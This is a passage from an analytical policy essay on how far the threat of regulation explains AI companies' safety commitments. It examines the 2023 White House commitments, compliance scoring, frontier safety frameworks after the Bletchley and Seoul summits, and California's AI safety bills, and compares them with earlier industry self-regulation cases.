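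Héritier and Eckert found that once the industries had headed off legislation, they faced only a weak threat of it while carrying out their promises. Officials had turned to self-regulation because companies had more technical expertise, and officials who lack that expertise will also struggle to tell when an industry is falling behind on its promises.

The two industries performed differently, though both should have slackened if the threat of legislation had been the only thing driving the companies. Héritier and Eckert attribute the difference to market incentives. Paper mills buy waste paper as a raw material, so a mill that recycles more may be doing so because it is good business. Recyclers of old PVC have to dig it up or pull it out of buildings, sort it, and then sell it in competition with cheap new plastic.

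Suppose two industries each promise a safety level of 7 to avoid a law that would require 10. The first would choose a level of 6 without any threat of a law, so the promise is worthwhile if the chance of a law is at least 6 per cent. The second would choose only 3, so it needs a chance of at least 33 per cent. The chance of a law then falls to 4 per cent for both.

| | First industry | Second industry |
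|---|---|---|
| Own-motive level | 6 | 3 |
| Chance of a law that makes a promise of 7 worthwhile | 6% | 33% |
| Level promised | 7 | 7 |
| Most it will deliver when the chance falls to 4% | 6.8 | 4.4 |

Nobody could have told the two industries apart when they made their promises. A threat can explain why an industry made a promise without explaining whether it kept it, and officials who deserve credit for securing the promise may deserve none for what the industry did afterward. Even if the first industry delivers nearly everything it promised, that doesn't show that the threat was strong or that officials supervised the agreement well.

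This is a problem for anyone who assesses AI safeguards by counting kept promises, because a developer with a perfect record may have promised only what it was going to do anyway. Its record is more informative on promises that were burdensome to keep, and still more informative on those where the burden grew after it made them.

### A threat that broke up an agreement

Officials can also make things worse by threatening an industry that is already regulating itself. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) uses interviews with 18 people involved, among other sources, to describe a European attempt to agree on a standard freight container.

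The international shipping container wastes space when loaded with the pallets that European warehouses use. European hauliers, railways and shipping lines had therefore developed their own containers, many of which didn't fit other companies' equipment. In the mid-1990s companies that combined road and rail transport began work on a common design in a committee of the European standards body, CEN. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement on two sizes. The larger could be lifted and stacked by crane and held up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held 25.

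To speed up the process, the European Commission proposed in 2003 to recognise the design as an official voluntary standard, and hinted at further measures if companies did not adopt it. The Commission would not say what these were. Rumours spread that governments would offer tax incentives or that older containers would have to be withdrawn from the market within a few years. Meyer judges that companies found the threat very credible.

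Companies that had ignored the committee now had a reason to attend. Barge operators complained that they could fit only three of the new containers side by side instead of four, losing a quarter of their capacity. Road hauliers and deep-sea shipping lines lobbied the Council, where national governments vote, and it dropped the proposal from its agenda after one round of discussion. Shipping lines persuaded the European Parliament to make the container narrower. It would then fit their ships but could no longer carry the pallets it had been designed for. CEN never held a vote, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008.

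Meyer concludes that not all companies want to avoid legislation, since a law can force rivals to adopt the design a company prefers. Meyer also concludes that self-regulation often depends on a small group of like-minded companies doing the work while others stay away. A threat of legislation gives those others more at stake, so they get involved. It also gives opponents more chances to block an agreement, because a law has to pass through institutions that a private committee's agreement does not.

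The case is weaker evidence against the threat explanation than it first appears. In the usual bargain, a company avoids a costly law by agreeing to something cheaper. Here the threatened law would have imposed the same design the committee was discussing, so a barge operator that helped the committee reach agreement would have brought that expense closer. The economic models would not predict that a company in that position would cooperate. The process may also have been in trouble already, since six years had passed between the preliminary agreement and the Commission's proposal. The Commission itself then changed its mind, as officials who preferred to let each form of transport develop separately gained influence.

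Still, how the threat was framed clearly mattered. If a government tells AI developers to agree on safety testing or face a stricter law, they have a common interest in agreeing. But if it threatens to make one developer's testing method compulsory, that developer's rivals have a reason to fight the method, even those that had no objection while it was voluntary.

### Surveillance after the promise

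None of these cases separates the pressure on companies before a promise from the pressure afterwards. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel came closer in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and looked at whether plants that had committed to finding and reporting their own violations then improved their compliance.

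Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were less likely to keep them.

The first two findings are compatible because they concern different moments. An explicit threat before the commitment brings in plants that would rather not have made one, and surveillance afterwards makes it risky to do nothing.

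Short and Toffel think that threats can undermine a company's own sense of obligation, but self-selection could produce much the same pattern. If willing plants sign up unprompted and reluctant ones wait for a threat, the threatened plants will do worse on average even if the threat didn't weaken their sense of obligation. Officials should use threats sparingly if Short and Toffel are right, but if threats only prompt reluctant companies to sign up, officials should keep making them and then watch those companies more closely.

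The threatened penalties in this study were also for breaking an existing law, and a regulator can impose those within months. Legislators who threaten a new law usually have no inspectors to check on companies afterwards. The finding about surveillance is probably safer to apply to AI than the finding about threats, because it doesn't depend on what kind of sanction companies fear.

American nuclear power is the best-known example of an industry code backed by a watchful regulator. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and credited the industry's programme with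 greatly reducing the risk of accidents.

Nuclear operators had other advantages. They were few, and regulation limited competition between them, so a plant that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less. Leading AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and a developer that delays for a few weeks to run safety tests can lose its lead.

### How a promise reduces the pressure to keep it

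Elections can weaken the threat of regulation by changing who is in office, but an industry's promise can also weaken it. In the experiments described earlier, from Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz's *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest voluntary programmes reduced support for much stricter rules.

People in such an experiment respond to a description of a programme before they can know whether companies will carry it out. If the public responds the same way, companies get much of the political benefit when they announce a promise, while most of the cost comes later. A company that cares only about avoiding a law then has a strong incentive to promise a lot and delay carrying it out.

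It makes sense that programmes with full membership had the strongest effect, because they look like a substitute for a law, while gaps in membership give legislators an obvious reason to act. But an association that wants every company to join has to admit the worst performers and can't ask much of them. This happened to some extent with Responsible Care. Its members polluted more than other companies of their size and type, and King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike.

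The experiments can't show how long the effect lasts. Voters who hear for several years that companies have missed their targets may want a law again, perhaps more than before. In the chemical industry, it took more than a decade for people to call for independent oversight and for the association to respond, even though anyone could look up the industry's emissions in a public inventory.

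## Using timing to judge the 2023 White House commitments

The simplest way to judge who deserves credit for an AI safeguard is to compare what a company did before officials threatened to regulate it, what it promised under the threat, and what it did afterwards. If a developer was already testing its models for dangerous capabilities before it promised to, and continued afterwards, the threat probably changed little. If it began testing only after the promise, officials have a better claim to the credit. The White House commitments of 2023 suit this comparison because they have a published text, exact dates and named signatories.

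### From GPT-4 to the signings

OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, on 14 March 2023. By then the federal government had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a framework for managing AI risks, but companies could ignore both without penalty.

Pressure on particular companies had begun by April, when Anne Neuberger raised watermarking with executives. On 4 May Harris and other officials met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The evening before, a reporter asked whether the meeting would lead to a push for legislation. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an official replied that Biden had been very clear about the need for Congress to act.

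Politico's profile of Bruce Reed, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, gives the fullest account of what followed. Reed was the deputy chief of staff who led the administration's work on AI. Officials told the four executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules for their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave the Washington AI Network (2024) a similar account, but he said the May meeting was about voluntary commitments from the start. Officials and companies therefore wrote the text together. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell who proposed most of the promises, or what officials asked for and didn't get.

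Congress was also taking an interest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for AI rules before a Senate Judiciary panel in May (The Washington Times, 2023), and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to senators on 25 July. Two senators had proposed a bill on whether AI could help people develop biological weapons, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, but it would only have examined the risk. The most immediate legal trouble for any of the companies came under existing law, when the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI in July (Tech Brew, *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*).

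Seven companies signed the commitments on 21 July. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Jeff Zients said that one purpose of legislation would be to make the promised actions last.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the promises as a bridge to government action and said an executive order was on its way. Biden signed that order on 30 October, 101 days after the first signing. Apple joined the commitments in July 2024.

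### What the companies signed

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) contains eight commitments, which the companies intended to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". If Congress never regulates, the commitments have no end date. A company that signed only to prevent a law therefore can't cite the text as permission to stop once that law has failed to pass.

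The clause is also consistent with companies expecting regulation whatever they promised, in which case signing would have been closer to early compliance. Reed told Axios that government would have to do a lot more and that he thought the companies recognised this.

Nobody could directly enforce the commitments. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that a company that broke a public promise could face action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceptive practices. Existing law therefore gave companies a reason to keep commitments that they may have signed because of the threat of a new law.

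The July commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than anything already released, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model weaker than GPT-4 without any of the promised tests or reports. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which made the promises meaningful for companies such as Cohere that were behind the leaders. But the September text also made red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law and the companies' existing contracts, which the July text had not done.

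Both versions omit some of the most costly decisions. Ee and O'Brien point out that the July commitments did not say how a company should weigh bad test results when deciding whether to release a model, or when it should let anyone download its model weights. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew that the vagueness might reflect what the companies were willing to accept, as the bargaining models would predict.

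### Which practices were new

The table uses April 2023 as the start of pressure from Washington. A practice counts as existing if at least one signatory already had it. Some of the evidence for later practice comes from the companies' own descriptions to Miller (2024), published in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*

| Commitment | By April 2023 | After signing | Type |
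|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | More than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its March release | By November 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI were also testing models with British and American government institutes | Extended |
| Sharing information about risks | Officials and companies were already in contact | Four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 | New |
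| Protecting model weights | Companies had commercial reasons to do this but published little | By the end of 2024 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had described some of their controls | Probably existing |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April, but it excluded harmful answers from the model | By November 2024 companies described paying people to find problems in their models | Extended |
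| Marking AI-made images and sound | Microsoft had helped found a standards group in 2021 | Microsoft marked DALL-E 3 images from late 2023; Amazon and Google had their own systems by November 2024 | New in most products |
| Publishing reports on models | Google researchers had proposed "model cards" in 2018; OpenAI published a similar report on GPT-4 in March 2023 | Reports accompanied Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude by June 2024 | Existing |
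| Research on harm to society | Companies had research and trust and safety teams | Google published studies of misuse by November 2024 | Existing |
| Using AI on society's problems | Google's DeepMind had released protein structure predictions in 2021 | By November 2024 Pfizer was using Claude in cancer research | Existing |

The wording of the July text supports some of these classifications. It mentions companies' "existing bug bounty programs", so the drafters knew companies already paid outsiders to find software flaws. The promise to watermark images and sound applies to products introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", which suggests that at least some companies did not yet have such a system.

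Watermarking is the best case for crediting officials, since several companies introduced it in the months after Neuberger requested it and they promised it. Zients was still pressing them on the day they signed, asking in an interview with Axios how fast it would happen. But the European Union was also drafting a requirement in its AI Act to mark AI-made content, so U.S. officials may deserve only part of the credit.

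The Frontier Model Forum is harder to judge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the signing, so they must have planned it while they were negotiating with the White House, if not earlier. Officials may also have helped without threatening anyone. Ee and O'Brien note that researchers had worried that antitrust law might prevent rivals from cooperating on safety, and that the White House's support might ease that fear. If it did, officials would deserve credit for removing an obstacle, a kind of help that the threat explanation leaves out.

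### What Wang and colleagues measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of what companies did afterwards. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models and whether it reports the models' limitations. Each of the 16 signatories earned one point for every indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met.

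Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreements were largely due to the vague wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for example, what a company must do to satisfy a promise of "protecting children".

The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

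The table gives the average for each commitment and compares the seven companies that signed in July 2023 with the nine that signed later. The group averages are calculated from Wang and colleagues' scores for individual companies.

| Commitment | All 16 | July 2023 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 92% | 100% | 86% |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% | 76% | 56% |
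| Research on harm to society | 55% | 71% | 42% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 75% | 36% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 19% |
| Using AI on society's problems | 35% | 43% | 30% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 38% | 0% |

The average score for weight security is 17 per cent in the study's abstract but 22.9 per cent in its results. The higher figure includes full marks for Palantir, which the study's text lists among the 11 companies that scored zero. The table counts Palantir's score as zero, as the text does.

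A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have acted. This matters most for weight security, because a company that explains its defences in detail may help someone steal the weights. Anthropic was the only company named in the text as disclosing a programme to detect insider threats, but others may have had one without disclosing it.

The score for marking images and sound, by contrast, is inflated, because many companies earned full marks simply for making no models that produce them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. That is still higher than the average for any other commitment, which strengthens the case that the watermarking promise mattered.

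### Why the scores need a baseline

Suppose two companies each meet 24 of the 30 indicators at the end of 2024 and score 80 per cent. One already met 22 before anyone threatened to regulate it, while the other met nine. Although their final scores are the same, the promise can account for an improvement of at most two indicators at the first company but up to 15 at the second.

Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed. Their automated search looked for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so some points may reflect things a company did months before July. The researchers recognise this gap and recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making such promises, partly to show whether the promises changed what they did.

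An investigator could build a baseline by applying the same indicators to documents that companies published by the end of March 2023. The difference between the two scores would still reflect influences other than the White House commitments. Models became much more capable, so developers had more reason to test them. Biden's executive order required developers to give the government detailed safety test results, as Buchanan explained to the Washington AI Network. The order remained in force until President Trump revoked it three weeks after the scoring period ended. Many of the same companies also signed further safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

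These promises overlap. Anthropic's web page on its commitments lists the same set of risk assessments under the White House commitments, an international code of conduct from the G7 countries and the Seoul commitments. Even if those assessments clearly improved after July 2023, we could not tell from the timing which promise had caused the improvement.

A comparison with developers that did not sign could remove some of these influences, but there are few good comparisons. Samsung, Naver and Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, are based outside the United States and answer mainly to other governments. xAI is American, but it was founded in 2023 and so has no earlier record.

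### Why early signatories scored higher

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for other companies. These two comparisons are almost the same, because every July signatory except Inflection had joined the Forum by the end of 2024. Without Inflection, the July average is also 74 per cent.

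Inflection signed early, stayed out of the Forum and scored 37 per cent, like several later signatories. Its score is weak evidence that joining the Forum matters more than signing early, because Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024. The low score may reflect the loss of the people who did its safety work.

Both the firm explanation and the threat explanation predict that the companies that signed first would do the most. On the firm explanation, those companies had the strongest motives of their own. Wang and colleagues favour a version of this, suggesting that the commitments suited the early signatories' business practices better. On the threat explanation, officials first approached the companies that a law on advanced models would hit hardest, and those companies did the most to avoid it. Adobe and Salesforce had less to fear from such a law,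 so they could wait until September and do less.

Much of the difference may come from the companies' businesses rather than their motives. The July signatories' lead was largest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and also large on red-teaming and weight security. A company that mostly uses other developers' models has fewer weights to protect and less reason to run these programmes. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments for being much the same for companies with very different businesses. Forum membership also helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, although that point adds only 3.3 percentage points to a company's score, compared with a gap of 34.

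Differences among the July signatories are somewhat more informative, because these companies faced the same officials in the same months. Excluding Inflection, their scores ranged from 67 to 83 per cent, a difference of five indicators. A common threat can't explain that difference by itself. Some companies may have had stronger motives of their own, been more willing to publish, or feared regulation more than others did. OpenAI, the highest scorer, was also the company under federal investigation.

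### When the dates mislead

The timing test depends on knowing when the threat began, and companies may learn of it long before the public does. On the call before the May meeting, officials announced that leading developers had agreed to let thousands of people test their models that August at DEF CON, a hacking convention. Michigan Public reports that the White House had encouraged the developers to take part, and the official on the call said the administration was in "constant contact" with AI companies. If the threat is dated from the meeting, the test would still count the agreement as the companies' own initiative.

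OpenAI's bug bounty opened in April, the month in which Neuberger met executives. The company may have planned it long before then, but we can't tell from the date alone. The executive order also took shape in private, through months of meetings in which Biden pressed technology executives about AI, according to Fortune (2023). Executives could have learned from those meetings what the government was likely to require and acted before any announcement. An earlier cut-off date would reduce this problem but not remove it, since the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021.

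The opposite mistake is to credit officials who asked for something companies were already doing. Officials who want a quick agreement have good reason to make such requests, and here they invited the companies to suggest the rules. Miller writes that Buchanan later praised developers for publishing a report with each major new model. OpenAI had done this for GPT-4 before the May meeting, so its later reports are weak evidence that the White House changed the company's behaviour.

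Yet a promise to continue an existing practice can make a difference if the company would otherwise have cut back. The policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke told Tech Brew that technology companies had been cutting trust and safety teams in the months before the July signing. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming ‘fast’* (2023), Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, said that market realities limited how far individual companies could go. If competition would have led a developer to cut its testing from six weeks to three, but its promise kept it testing for six, the timing test would show no change. Yet testing would have lasted twice as long as it would have without the promise.

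## Comparing first movers with followers on frontier safety frameworks

The timing test compares a company with its own past, and a second test compares companies with one another. If the threat of regulation leads companies to adopt a safeguard, those most exposed to the threat should adopt it first, and adoption should follow official requests. If companies act from their own motives, some should adopt it before anyone asks, and their approaches should differ.

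Frontier safety frameworks suit this comparison because the White House commitments of July 2023 did not include one and left open what to do about bad test results.

### Where the idea came from

The idea for frontier safety frameworks came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. It proposed them in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". When Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, it thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach.

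Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day and required Anthropic's existing standards, which overlapped heavily with its recent promises to the White House. Level 3 would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic would then need much stronger security, and would not release a model if expert testers could get seriously dangerous help from it. It left level 4 undefined. Most of the policy's burden would therefore come with later models.

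It is uncertain whether Anthropic acted without being asked. Britain was preparing to host a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), it published its aims for the summit on 4 September, and one was to agree on what individual companies should do. At some point that month the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, so the request may have reached Anthropic before it published its own.

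But Anthropic had probably started writing its policy long before the British request. Dario Amodei told the summit that he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on it for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs (*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*). If those were the three months before publication, they began in June, though that was in the middle of the White House negotiations.

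The British government and Anthropic were also listening to some of the same people. On the day Anthropic published its policy, ministers told Parliament that Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, was joining the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce. Similarities between Britain's request and Anthropic's policy are therefore weak evidence that either influenced the other.

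### One request, seven answers

Britain asked the seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July about nine areas of safety, listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", which was much the same as ARC Evals' proposal. The threat behind the request was mild. Ministers had published a white paper on AI regulation in March but had no bill, and the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said its suggested processes were not policy that had to be enacted.

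Seven companies received the same request at about the same time and all responded, so the differences between their answers are informative. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* largely repeated the company's existing policy. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team and promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". A forum review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers best, DeepMind's much worse and Meta's worse still.

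The companies later published full frameworks in roughly that order. OpenAI's came out in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took until February 2025, some 17 months after the request, and Inflection never published one. The request can explain why all seven wrote something in October 2023, but not why some had a framework within months while others took more than a year.

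Exposure to regulation is a slightly better explanation of which companies published frameworks first. Anthropic and OpenAI sold almost nothing except access to their most advanced models, so a strict law on such models could have crippled them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had other large businesses to rely on. Google did too, yet it published its framework nine months before those three.

### Followers with two reasons to act

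OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Under the framework, OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. A model would count as a medium cyber risk, for example, if it helped attackers carry out key tasks at least twice as fast. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) adds that the company would stop developing a model if it couldn't get the risk below critical.

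This design differed from Anthropic's in having finer gradations and a category for persuasion. A company that only wanted to satisfy officials could have copied its rival with less effort, so the differences count somewhat in favour of the explanation that credits the firms.

OpenAI mentioned two influences on its framework. It called the framework "one more way" of meeting its July commitments, and it recognised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies. Madry, the head of OpenAI's preparedness team, also cited the July commitments in a statement to senators. Companies gain from telling legislators that they keep their promises, so his statement is weak evidence of why OpenAI acted. OpenAI gained less from praising a competitor's idea, which makes that acknowledgement a bit more believable. By December, however, OpenAI had both a government request and a rival's example,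 so the dates don't show how much each influenced it.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next international summit, in Seoul. Anthropic (2026) claims that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its example "within a few months". That is fair for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, and the date suggests that the summit influenced it at least as much as Anthropic's example did. *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a later forum review, criticized Google DeepMind's framework for not yet containing any publicly known concrete policies.

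### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what each framework had to contain. Each company would define thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if it failed to do so. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

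Three of the sixteen companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) already had frameworks, while the other thirteen were promising something new. OpenAI said at the time that the commitments matched steps it had already taken.

The table shows the order in which companies adopted their frameworks. The last column shows how many of nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, METR found in each company's framework in December 2025.

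| Company | Published | Official requests by then | Frameworks already out | Elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain, in the same month | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Britain | 1 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Britain | 2 | 9 |
| Magic | 2024 | Not among the first 16 at Seoul | 3 or 4 | 7 |
| Naver | 2024 | Seoul | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Britain, Seoul | 5 or more | 9 |
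| Microsoft | February 2025 | Britain, Seoul | 5 or more | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Britain, Seoul | 5 or more | 8 |
| G42 | February 2025 | Seoul | 5 or more | 9 |
| xAI | February 2025 | Seoul | 5 or more | 6 |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | Seoul | 5 or more | 4 |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Not among the first 16 at Seoul | 5 or more | 5 |

The deadline clearly affected when companies published. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by March 2025. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit that February, listed five companies launching theirs at about the same time.

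Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Trump's return to office had weakened the threat of American regulation before the deadline for the Seoul promises. If fear of American law was the main reason for those promises, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had a good excuse to miss the deadline. Europe's AI Act still applied to them, though, and they may have finished most of the drafting in 2024. A public promise with a date may also work through embarrassment, since journalists and campaigners can easily see who has missed it.

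Embarrassment did not move every company. Six of the thirteen that were due to publish a new framework had not published one for severe risks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM summarised its existing practices, Samsung wrote about AI on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute published nothing that METR counted. Mistral is hard to reconcile with the view that the threat of regulation drove companies to publish. The AI Act applied to it at home in France, so on a simple reading it should have been among the first.

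The contents of the frameworks offer limited help in comparing first movers with followers. In METR's count, the first three companies have all nine elements, while the other nine companies average 6.9. But Meta, Microsoft and G42 also have all nine, and a late adopter can borrow a detailed framework as easily as a vague one. METR examined the December 2025 versions, after the early companies had revised theirs, and counted only whether an element was present, not how strong it was. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the frameworks against the Seoul text and found that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short of some part of their promise.

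### A company that wants a law

When Anthropic explained in 2026 why it was loosening the policy, it listed what it had hoped to achieve in 2023. The policy was meant to force Anthropic's staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It was also meant to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would adopt similar policies that might become industry standards or inform laws. Anthropic expected that the safeguards for very advanced models would be too hard for one company to manage alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time they were needed.

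Anthropic mentioned some of these noble motives at the time, rather than inventing them afterwards as companies can. In September 2023 it said it hoped for a race to the top and wanted to inspire policymakers. At Bletchley, Amodei called frontier safety policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

Anthropic fits neither explanation well because it adopted its policy partly in the hope that legislators would use it as a basis for regulation. That hope distinguishes it from a company trying to avoid regulation, but it also means that Anthropic's reasons for acting depended partly on what governments might do.

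The company in the worked example would choose a safety level of 4 if nobody else were going to change, and moving to 7 costs it 9. Suppose it cares about the safety of the whole industry and places a value of 30 on every developer being at 7. If publishing a framework at 7 raises the chance of that by 40 percentage points, through imitation and legislation together, the expected gain is 12 and the move is worthwhile. If no government would legislate and imitation alone raises the chance by 20 points, the expected gain is 6 and the company won't move to 7. So in the first case the prospect of regulation accounts for part of the safeguard, even though the company never feared regulation.

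Adopting safety policies early to encourage a law can backfire by making the law less likely, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model. Amodei's insistence that the policies were only a prototype makes sense as an attempt to prevent that.

### Bids to shape the rules

A more cynical reading is that companies published the early frameworks to shape the coming law, since the first company to publish has the best chance of seeing its own practices become legal requirements.

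There is some evidence that the first movers' policies shaped later regulation. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, published in July 2023, noted that policymakers were considering new laws and promised research that could "help inform regulation", including ways to assess dangerous capabilities. Britain's request soon included capability scaling, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. Stilgoe's *Figuring on Biggering* treats the scaling policies as a lesson in how companies frame the issues. The framing was narrow. Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a law copied from it would not have covered biased hiring software.

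But influence on the law does not prove motive, since a company that sincerely believes in its safeguards would also want the law to require them. Better evidence of motive would be a letter or draft amendment in which a company proposed its own framework as the most a law should require. It would also be evidence if a company pressed for requirements that it could meet cheaply and its rivals could not, or if it published a framework while officials were drafting the law and then spent nothing on implementing it.

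Amodei's remarks at Bletchley suggest that the policy did affect Anthropic's safety spending. He said that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had to hire much faster to be ready for level 3, and that missing the policy's deadlines would delay training and products. Hiring records could confirm or refute this. But Williams and Freund note that the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and according to the later forum review, Anthropic had made its commitment to pause sound firmer than it was. A company seeking a lenient law might write such a policy, but so might one that couldn't foresee what it would face in three years.

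### How the comparison misleads

If the seven companies that Britain asked had been equally likely to go first, Anthropic, the one with the strongest reputation for safety, would have done so one time in seven by chance. Anthropic also owes part of that reputation to having gone first, so the reputation is hardly independent evidence. In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, one of two identical firms may make most of the effort that keeps regulators away, so even a lone first mover could be responding to the threat of regulation.

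Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the twelve frameworks are not twelve independent decisions. If the later companies were mostly copying, whatever led Anthropic to write its framework also indirectly led to the others. Governments copied existing practice too. At Seoul they asked sixteen companies for something that three already had, so a company responding to the official deadline was also indirectly following Anthropic and METR. Officials can still claim credit for spreading the practice, and perhaps for Amazon or G42 adopting it at all.

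Exposure to regulation also rises with the size of a company's models. The UK Government aimed its suggestions at the few organisations working at the frontier and did not expect lower-risk developers to consider as many measures. The developers of the largest models receive these requests and have the most to fear from both a law and an accident. They also have enough staff to write a long policy. Both explanations therefore predict that they will adopt frameworks before small developers do.

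Exceptions to that pattern are more useful. Magic, a small coding start-up, was neither on Britain's list nor among the first sixteen signatories at Seoul, yet it published a framework before Meta or Microsoft. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both based in the United Arab Emirates, signed at Seoul, but only G42 published a framework. Pressure from their home government can't easily explain that difference. However, G42 is a business with foreign partners to reassure and the institute is a state-backed research centre, so their other motives differed.

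## Comparing California's AI safety bills with what companies already did

The first two tests used promises that companies had helped to write. A third test compares a law, clause by clause, with what companies were doing beforehand. If a clause requires something that no company did, the legislature deserves the credit when companies start doing it. If a clause copies existing practice, legislators still deserve part of the credit when companies adopted that practice because of an earlier bill.

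California is useful for this comparison because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on AI safety. SB 1047 failed in September 2024, and SB 53 became law a year later. Any practice that companies adopted in between could be a response to the first bill.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to Bustamante. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

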